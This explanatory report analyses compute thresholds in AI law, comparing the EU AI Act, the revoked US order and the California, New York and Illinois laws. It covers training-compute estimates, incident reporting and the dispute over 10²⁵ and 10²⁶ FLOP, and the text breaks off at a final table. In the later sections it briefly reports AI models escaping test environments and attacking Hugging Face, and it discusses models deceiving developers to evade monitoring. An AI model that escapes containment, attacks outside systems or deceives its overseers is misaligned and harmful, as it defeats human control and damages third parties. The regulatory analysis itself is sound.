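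Developers also put compute into work that may not appear in a model's total. DistilBERT, an early small model that learned from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the compute. Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, a separate model that scores the answers, and Epoch AI says compute rules leave out the compute used to build it. Some apparent efficiency is therefore uncounted compute. Mertens and colleagues calculated each model's compute from its parameters and tokens alone, so a model that learned from a more powerful one would look unusually efficient in their results.

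### Inference compute and tools

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor the revoked US order attaches duties to inference compute, although using more of it can improve a finished model's answers without further training. Ansari suggests that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10²⁴ in a model that reasons for longer or tries many times.

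That hundredfold saving is an illustration, as Ansari gives no measurement for it. Ansari also calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", which seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues. But their 88% figure comes from data that exclude reasoning models, where inference compute has made the most difference. Their result describes the frontier before reasoning models became dominant, and no equivalent public analysis covers the models that followed.

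Whoever runs a model has to pay for inference compute again with every new problem, whereas a developer pays for training once. Using inference compute to make many attempts also helps only if somebody can tell which one succeeded. Testing whether an attack on a computer system works is often easy, but testing a laboratory procedure can take weeks and needs equipment and skill. Training compute is therefore probably a worse guide to hacking ability than to the ability to help with biological weapons.

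Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 performs significantly better when it can use tools, and that Claude Code makes Anthropic's Claude much better at programming by connecting it to other software. A company can release such tools long after it has trained and reported a model.

### From capability to risk

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain to support thresholds. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the case against thresholds for policymakers. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it sells language models that such rules could cover.

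Cohere compares counting FLOP to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage. The same wattage can be safe in a refrigerator and deadly in a loose wire. A model that searches historical records poses different risks from a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes. Harmful training data can produce harmful output at any level of compute, and safety training can make a capable model less likely to help with an attack. Ansari says, however, that fine-tuning can remove a model's internal safeguards, though controls run by the company that hosts it may remain in place.

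Specialised biological models are the clearest example of a danger that a general compute threshold could miss. These models learn from sequences such as DNA or proteins and may help design new ones. They don't need to write essays or code, and have typically used much less compute than large language models. The US order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that use biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The lower figure reflected a judgement that such models could be hazardous at a smaller scale, not a measured relationship between compute and biological harm. The EU's threshold applies only to general-purpose models, so a model that can only design proteins may fall outside it however much compute it used.

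Cohere's evidence on capability is weaker than its argument about risk. Cohere says that small models increasingly outperform large ones, and cites Falcon 180B losing to models such as Llama 3 8B and Cohere's own Command R+. But it compares the models by parameter count. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, a very large amount for a model of its size, so the gap between it and Falcon 180B is smaller in training compute than in parameters. Cohere also cites research in which engineers removed many of a trained model's parameters without hurting its performance. This shows that developers can shrink a model after training, but not that they could have trained it with less compute.

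The usual answer to Hooker and Cohere, given by Heim and Koessler, is that compute only has to work as a first filter. Epoch AI also thinks it could serve this purpose, and Ansari considers it a useful but insufficient pre-screen. Cohere itself does not consider thresholds entirely without merit, and it recommends using other criteria alongside compute. On the first-filter view, a large but inefficient model above the threshold puts its developer and the regulator through an unnecessary examination. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious, because nobody may examine it at all.

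Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond data allow a small test. They include compute estimates for 20 models, five of them above 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a regulator wanted to examine every model that scored at least 40%. Of the five that did, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have selected only Llama 3.1 405B and Nemotron-4 340B. It would have missed Llama 3.1 70B and two DeepSeek models, and selected three models that scored below 40%. The 20 models do not include the highest scorers of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which both reached 58%, because Epoch AI had no compute estimate for either. If both were above 10²⁵ FLOP, as seems likely, the threshold would have selected the strongest models but still missed three of the seven that scored at least 40%.

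## Why do laws use training compute, and what do they require?

A threshold that misses some capable models may still be the best option if a law has to apply to a model before anyone can test it. Heim and Koessler argue this, as does *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a study from the Institute for Law & AI. Lennart Heim co-wrote both, so they aren't independent support for each other.

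### The argument

Put as premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few general-purpose models may make large-scale harm possible, but examining every model closely would cost too much.
2. Regulators therefore need a cheap way to choose which models to examine, and it has to work before a model is finished because some precautions are needed during training.
3. Training compute is easy to count, available early, open to outside checks and hard to reduce without losing capability. It also rises with a model's capability and its developer's resources.
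4. No other measure does as well on all of these together.

The conclusion is that laws should use training compute to choose which models need closer examination.

Training compute is a single number that regulators can compare across models and types of chip, if developers count it the same way. There is no industry standard for counting it, but Heim and Koessler don't think the exact method matters much because pre-training compute has been growing so fast. The method still matters, though, when a developer stops just below a threshold.

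Developers can estimate a large training run's compute before it starts, because a run can occupy tens of thousands of chips and they plan it carefully. The final total may differ from the plan, since a developer may extend reinforcement learning if the model keeps improving. Even a rough estimate lets a law require developers to protect the model from theft during training.

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run costs about $70 million at 10²⁶ FLOP and $7 million at 10²⁵. They assume an H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. Even at that price, their estimate looks low, because 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation in BF16, which would cost $126 million. Most start-ups and university researchers could not afford a 10²⁶ run at either estimate. But Heim and Koessler also report that the computing power a dollar buys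 doubles about every 2.1 years for machine-learning chips. The same run would therefore cost a tenth as much after seven years, so a fixed threshold protects small developers less as time passes.

Cloud companies already record chip-hours to bill their customers, so they could independently confirm how much computing a developer bought without seeing its model or data. A developer that trains in its own data centres has no cloud supplier to do this, and a bill for chip-hours doesn't show how much of the time went into one model.

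With the same training methods, a developer that uses less compute gets a weaker model. To limit that loss, a company might evade a compute threshold by training several models below it and combining their outputs, or by moving its work to a country with looser rules. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as natural progress rather than evasion, although these can also keep a capable model below a fixed threshold.

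The argument depends most on the link between capability and risk, which Heim and Koessler call perhaps the most controversial. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so the correlation between compute and risk can be much weaker than any of them. Hypothetically, if each were 0.8 and the errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Reasoning training and the use of more compute at inference have since further weakened the link between training compute and capability.

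Compute is a number, and a rough estimate of it exists before training. These two advantages are close to yes-or-no, while the others hold to varying degrees, and several of those are likely to weaken as chips get cheaper and training methods improve.

The claim that no other measure does better than training compute rests largely on the problems with capability tests. Scores can change with the wording of a prompt, or rise because the test questions were in the training data. Outside evaluators need extensive access to the model, and a developer could deliberately train a model to score badly. It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. But *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats capabilities as a closer guide to risk than compute, so compute is the better measure only for the first selection.

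### What the filter is for

Heim and Koessler argue that cruder measures of risk should trigger cheaper and less final requirements, so they would use compute only as an initial filter. A developer that crosses a compute threshold can reasonably be required to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks, but expensive safeguards should wait for the results of the tests and risk assessment.

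They make an exception for a few precautions that would come too late if everyone waited for test results, such as protecting the model's weights (its parameters) from theft. A developer should be able to drop these precautions if the tests show they are unnecessary. Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason to examine a model, not a finding that it is dangerous. The US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks in a similar way. It first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a fuller assessment only if it does.

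Most AI rules would not use compute under this approach. Whether a hiring system discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a small model can infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 opinion piece, defends a similar two-stage system. It argues that testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would hurt start-ups and require thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to have them. It suggests setting the threshold between the current generation of models and the next, testing every model above it, and raising the threshold if the tests find nothing dangerous. This assumes that dangerous capabilities have not yet appeared. If the tests do find one, there is no longer a case for raising the threshold, and regulators have to decide what to do about smaller models that may soon gain the same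 ability. The article deliberately leaves that question aside.

The filter's purpose also helps explain why the EU and the United States chose different thresholds. In 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's threshold covered models at the frontier, while the US order's threshold was meant for models that did not exist yet. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP.

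### The rules compared

| Rule | Threshold in operations | What counts | Other conditions | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Computing power used in training | None based on revenue or cost | Notify the government, report on security, share safety test results | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
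| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ for a presumption of systemic risk | Pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and similar work before release | The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate other models | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, maintain security | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original training and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes | More duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a transparency report and report incidents; large developers also need a safety framework | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
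| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Follows California's definition | Large developers defined by the same revenue | Similar to California's | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Same revenue condition | Similar to California's, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start a year later |

The US order mostly required reporting. Companies had to share the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, but the order did not require them to do it. Heim and Koessler thought companies would feel pressure to test anyway, because reporting no tests would look irresponsible. According to a summary of the Illinois law on the legal news site Mondaq, a later order from President Trump set up a voluntary system for frontier models. It did not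 define those models by compute and left the definition to the director of the National Security Agency.

The European Commission's guidelines also use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models have documentation, transparency and copyright duties. EU law presumes that those models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and it gives their providers further duties.

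The EU and California can also reach different totals for the same model. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and another 2 × 10²⁵ to generate private synthetic data. The EU counts both, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the developer could argue that its model is below the state threshold. The model would be far above the EU's threshold either way.

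### California's law and its predecessor

California's legislature passed its first compute-based bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing cost more than $100 million. Governor Newsom vetoed it and questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation rather than a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold but no cost condition.

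The cost condition would have made the law cover less over time. If 10²⁶ operations cost $126 million and prices halve every 2.1 years, a run of that size would cost less than $100 million after about eight months. From then on, the amount of compute a developer could use without being covered would double every 2.1 years. SB 53 uses the developer's revenue instead, so cheaper chips do not exempt a model.

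The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, or has started training a model and intends to use enough compute for it to qualify. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a start-up controlled by a large company has to include that company's revenue.

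Suppose a start-up with $40 million in revenue and no affiliates trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. When it releases the model, it must publish its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. It must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

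If the developer had $600 million in revenue, it would have several more duties:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it yearly and comply with it
- summarise its risk assessments, and the role of any outside evaluators, when it releases a model
- send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months
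- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

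The theft of a model's weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, or to harm from a catastrophic risk. But a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident before anyone is hurt, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

SB 53 resembles the two-stage system that Heim and Koessler recommend, except that the developer largely controls the second stage. Compute determines who is covered, but each large developer sets its own capability thresholds, describes how it will respond to them, and must then follow what it wrote. The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. A smaller developer that failed to publish its transparency report would break the law without facing that fine.

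The transparency report doesn't have to include the model's training compute, so a company could comply fully with the law without publishing the number that determines whether the law applies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article, as shown in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The first version also included a $100 million compute-cost condition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure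 from the technology industry. The law caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, makes Illinois the first of the three states to require outside audits. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report. OpenAI, which has an interest in what the law requires, endorsed the bill.

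The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a version of the bill from May, would let the auditor see unredacted documents and bar the developer from making payment depend on the result. The auditor would check whether the company had substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency requirements and assess its internal controls, but would not decide whether the model is safe. A company with weak capability thresholds could therefore pass if it had followed the law and its own framework.

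Illinois also sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting critical safety incidents. A developer has 72 hours from when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft.

The state laws and the EU's rules also differ on models that one company builds and another modifies. Suppose a developer releases an open model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, and an unrelated company uses another 6 × 10²⁵ to improve it. That is more than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's guidelines the second company would normally become the provider of the modified model. California counts a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet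 the threshold. The second company probably doesn't qualify, although the law requires counting the original training run, which leaves some room for dispute.

### One model under the EU procedure

Suppose a company plans a dense model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Pre-training will take 6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company also expects to use 10²⁴ FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 2 × 10²⁴ for post-training, which brings the total to 2.1 × 10²⁵.

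**Notification.** The company approves the plan on 1 March and will start pre-training on 1 April. Article 52 of the AI Act requires it to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once it knows that the model will cross the threshold. The deadline is 15 March, before training begins. On 10,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation, pre-training would take about 53 days and finish in late May. If the company had instead planned a total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later decided to extend reinforcement learning until the total reached 1.1 × 10²⁵, the two weeks would start with that decision.

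Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk. Because the definition refers to the most advanced models without fixing a date, Heim and Koessler read it as a standard that rises as those models improve.

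**Rebuttal.** The company can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk even though it crossed the threshold. Heim and Koessler expect evidence for this to come from evaluations and risk assessments, but the company can't evaluate a model it hasn't trained. If it notifies the Commission in March, it can argue only from the planned design and earlier models. Once the model exists, the company might show that it performs far below the leading ones, which would bear directly on whether it has high-impact capabilities. But a model that far behind can still be dangerous.

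If the company succeeds, it can stop the additional evaluations and drop precautions it took only because of the presumption. It still has the duties that apply to every general-purpose model.

If the company doesn't contest the presumption, or fails to overcome it, Article 55 requires it to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties are broad, and codes of practice fill in the details. A company that follows a code is presumed to comply with the Act, but it can also show compliance in another way.

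Article 55 goes further than the filter Heim and Koessler describe, because it requires providers of models above the threshold to reduce risks as well as examine them. Heim and Koessler think the codes can resolve this mismatch by making the required safeguards depend on evaluation results.

A developer that stays below 10²⁵ FLOP may still have these duties. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, and the number of users. The EU can therefore cover a highly capable model that needed little compute, but only if someone notices it first.

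The company in this example would have no frontier-developer duties in California, New York or Illinois, because training its model took about a fifth of the compute at which those states' laws apply.

### Who can change the threshold

The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold and add other indicators through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation. The US order gave the Secretary of Commerce a similar power. California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions of a frontier model and its developers by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them.

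The department must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether an outsider can verify the result. Heim and Koessler claim these as the main practical advantages of compute, so a replacement would have to do well on them too. Illinois's May text requires yearly reports, starting in 2029, that include any recommended changes. In both states, a recommendation changes the threshold only if lawmakers amend the law.

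## Which models do the thresholds catch, and which do they miss?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year if developers keep enlarging their training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the three US state laws (both ranges are 90% confidence intervals). On these numbers, a tenfold cut in the threshold, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, would slightly more than double the number of models above it.

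The forecast first estimates how much computing power will be available for AI, then splits that between training models and running them, and finally divides the training part among models of different sizes, following the trends of 2017 to 2023.

As an invented example, suppose the world's AI chips can perform 4 × 10²⁸ operations in a year and developers use half of that for training. If a quarter of the training compute goes to models that take 10²⁷ FLOP each, and another quarter to models that take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, developers will finish five of the larger models and 25 of the smaller ones. All 30 exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. But if developers put four-fifths of their training compute into experiments that never become finished models, and divide the rest in the same proportions as before, only six models will exceed it.

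The result therefore depends heavily on how developers divide their compute, and the data on this end before reasoning training became common. Nobody can test a forecast for 2028 yet, or check it well in the meantime without public compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. The most relevant new evidence comes from Anthropic.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute the company uses to train Claude models. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some took much less, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish said that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

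He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute. He also expects progress to speed up as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. He still thinks compute is important to AI development, but wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

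Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, repeated the statement about 10²⁶ FLOP the same day and published data on pre-training loss, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 compared with 0.902) but also a lower score (137 compared with 149).

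Kaplan argues that large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pre-training loss. His figures support that, but they don't show that the models needed little total compute, because loss doesn't measure compute and the reinforcement learning could have used a lot of it.

Anthropic had made a similar statement in early 2025, when it told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not count as a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the note on his blog. If 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $126 million, $30–50 million would buy roughly 2.4 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. That is compatible with the 2026 statement, since a model could use twice as much compute as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and still be below 10²⁶ FLOP.

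McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so "most" could mean six in ten or nine in ten. Counting models also gives a small, cheap one the same weight as a flagship. Anthropic sells Claude in several sizes, from Haiku up to Fable, and the largest models may be the exceptions above 10²⁶. If so, a 10²⁶ threshold would still catch the models that most concern a regulator, although McCandlish's remark about the frontier suggests it would miss some of them.

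He also didn't explain what Anthropic counted. Counting private synthetic data, or all the answers its models generated during reinforcement learning, could move a model above 10²⁶.

No outsider has checked the claim. Anthropic has some reason to make it, because it makes the company look more efficient than its rivals and supports the law Anthropic wants. But the disclosure gives competitors information that AI companies normally keep secret, and it strengthens the case for stricter rules on Anthropic itself. So the claim is fairly credible as a rough statement but too vague to determine whether a particular model is above a threshold.

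The forecast implies that a little under half of the models above 10²⁵ FLOP will also be above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, so a company with most of its models below 10²⁶ in 2026 does not obviously contradict it. It would be more surprising if all the leading developers had most of their models below 10²⁶, since they have the most hardware. McCandlish said Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures.

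California's main duties apply to companies, so its law can still cover Anthropic even if most Claude models fall below the threshold. A single model above 10²⁶ FLOP makes a company a frontier developer, and McCandlish's wording suggests that Anthropic has at least one. With its revenue, Anthropic would then have to publish a safety framework. But the duty to publish a transparency report before release applies only to frontier models, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, so Anthropic could legally release a Claude model below the threshold without one.

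California's legislators chose this limit. A September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly lists changes that narrowed SB 53 to address opponents' concerns, including one that excluded foundation models that don't meet the compute threshold. In the EU, any of these Claude models above 10²⁵ FLOP would already be presumed to pose systemic risk.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and tools. California's law did not require OpenAI to report this, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. McCandlish said that relying on a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone had left the incident outside regulation, according to IT之家.

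This may be true, but McCandlish can't know it from Anthropic's own data, since he says the company has no access to other developers' training figures. Another explanation is SB 53's high bar for the incidents that companies must report, which Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, and a break-in at a software company may involve none of these. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, makes the same criticism of a federal bill that borrows California's figures of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths.

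OpenAI's models might still have qualified under SB 53's category for models that deceive their developer, which requires no injury, but it is unclear whether they met its other conditions.

A developer has to report an incident only if both the model and the incident qualify. Lowering the compute threshold could have made a difference only if OpenAI's models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train and were therefore excluded. Even then, the incident might not have met the harm requirement.

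Governor Newsom's order of 18 September 2026 focused on the incidents, asking state agencies how to expand reporting to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including the recent hackings. The Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. The report is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The governor announced it two days later.

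*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. In response, it proposes broader incident reporting, state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. It doesn't mention the 10²⁶ threshold or name Hugging Face, so it doesn't support the claim that the compute threshold was why California's law missed the attack.

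The recommendations would remove the harm requirement, so companies would have to report any loss of control, and would cut the deadline for most reports from 15 days to two, according to Rob Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He also reports that California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, so the company can face legal action even without a duty to report.

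If lawmakers broaden the range of incidents developers must report but keep the definition of a frontier model, the compute threshold will matter more. Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP breaks into another company's systems without injuring anyone. Today, both the harm requirement and the compute threshold could exempt the incident from reporting. After the change, the threshold might be the only reason the model's developer didn't have to report it.

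The governor's announcement refers to new standards for "all AI companies", while Wiblin describes standards for large frontier companies. The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature, which returns on 7 December, adopts them.

### The dispute over 10²⁵ and 10²⁶

Anthropic supported SB 53 but described its 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, according to McCandlish. In its June 2026 Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal rules with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least once a year. The framework suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models take less compute to train.

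Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft bill. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected the next day. He wrote on X that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). On 30 November, he argued that large companies could absorb the costs of such rules more easily than small developers. He also said that 10²⁵ FLOP was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI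 Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Sacks's hundredfold figure is plausible for the largest training runs. The largest known run, Grok 4's, used about 50 times as much compute as the proposed threshold. If the largest run had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4's release, it would have reached about 250 times the threshold. EconoTimes names no model or source for the figure of 10²⁷.

But the models with the most training compute are not always the most capable. McCandlish's statement, four days after Sacks's remarks, implies that some frontier models were trained with less than ten times the compute set by the proposed threshold. If he is right, 10²⁵ FLOP is much closer to the frontier than Sacks suggests, at least for Anthropic. Sacks's comparison is also weak evidence about how dangerous a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP is.

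The size condition in Anthropic's framework largely answers the objection about the cost to small developers, provided that the bill keeps the condition. The table compares the framework with California's law for four invented companies with no affiliates.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Yearly AI revenue | Yearly AI research spending | California's law | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
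| Ordinary start-up | 3 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | $200 million | No duties | No duties |
| Start-up with a very large model | 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | $300 million | Basic duties | No duties |
| Research company without a product | 3 × 10²⁵ | None | $1.5 billion | No duties | Full duties |
| Established AI company | 8 × 10²⁵ | $5 billion | $4 billion | No duties | Full duties |

The ordinary start-up has no duties under either system. If compliance cost $5 million a year, that would be an eighth of the start-up's revenue, but less than 1% of revenue for a company covered because it earns more than $500 million. The research company has no revenue, so Sacks could fairly call it a start-up that Anthropic's proposal would burden, but $5 million would be only a third of a percent of its research spending.

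Sacks has a better argument about the long run. At $126 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, a run of 10²⁵ costs about $13 million. If the price halves every 2.1 years, the same run will cost about $3 million in four years. Almost any large technology company could then afford to cross the threshold, and only the size condition would limit the law's reach. As more companies earn over $500 million from AI, the law could cover many that are far from the frontier. That fits Sacks's warning about most of Silicon Valley, but those companies would be large businesses, not small developers.

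The rules could also hurt small companies indirectly, for example if they led a large developer to raise its prices or stop releasing open models. The size condition doesn't prevent this. Sacks's reported remarks don't include an estimate of these effects.

Anthropic has an interest in this dispute too. A fixed compliance cost matters less to Anthropic than to a competitor that has just passed $500 million in revenue. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported in August that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has replied to this kind of criticism by saying that the company tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies. McCandlish says a threshold of 10²⁵ would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently. This would be true if competitors' comparable models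 already exceed 10²⁶, but no public figures show whether they do.

Anthropic has also changed its definition of a large developer. Its earlier proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, suggested a cutoff of about $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in research or capital spending. The June framework's revenue cutoff is five times higher, so it leaves out more small companies.

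A size condition can exempt small companies from some or all duties even if they build dangerous models. In the table, the start-up with the very large model has basic duties in California and none under Anthropic's framework. According to CNA, the draft federal bill would also override certain state laws, so it might remove the start-up's California duties. SB 53's findings, as reproduced by ETO AGORA, say that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary.

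The EU already applies a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP regardless of company size, so the ordinary start-up in the table would have to notify the European Commission if it offered its model in the EU. For large companies that sell in both markets, a US threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would mostly add duties on models that the EU's rules already cover.

### Keeping a threshold current

A legislature can let an agency revise the threshold, schedule changes to it in the law, or tie it to the largest known training run.

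Some laws and proposals let a government body revise the thresholds. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Government Operations Agency set new ones. If the agency had not acted by January 2027, the original definition would have stayed in force, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. A proposed ballot measure, the California Attorney General's *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, refers to 10²⁶ FLOP "or the adjusted threshold set by Commission regulation". The EU's law gives the European Commission a similar power.

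An agency can respond to evidence that lawmakers did not foresee, but companies may oppose giving it that discretion. In July 2025, SB 53 still allowed California's attorney general to update the definition of a large developer, according to the California State Assembly. By September, legislators had removed that power and a requirement for independent audits.

SB 1047 would also have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation automatically each year. A compute threshold could change automatically too, but lawmakers would have to choose whether it rises or falls. It has to fall as training methods improve if the law is meant to keep covering models with a given capability, and rise as training runs grow if the law is meant to cover only the largest models. The rate is also hard to choose, because estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency range from about 3-fold to 60-fold.

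A law could set a relative threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a certain fraction of the compute used for the largest one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that this would catch about seven models a year if the fraction were about a third, about 15 if it were a tenth, and 21 or 22 if it were about a thirtieth. These numbers stay roughly the same from year to year, although the confidence intervals are wide. A regulator could therefore plan its staffing more easily than under a fixed threshold, which a growing number of models cross each year.

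Suppose a law starts with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, and developers release five models in 2028:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| B | 8 × 10²⁶ |
| C | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| D | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| E | 8 × 10²⁴ |

Model D is as capable as Model A because its developer has better training methods. The law's coverage in 2028 depends on how the threshold has changed:

| Method | Threshold in 2028 (FLOP) | Models covered |
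|---|---|---|
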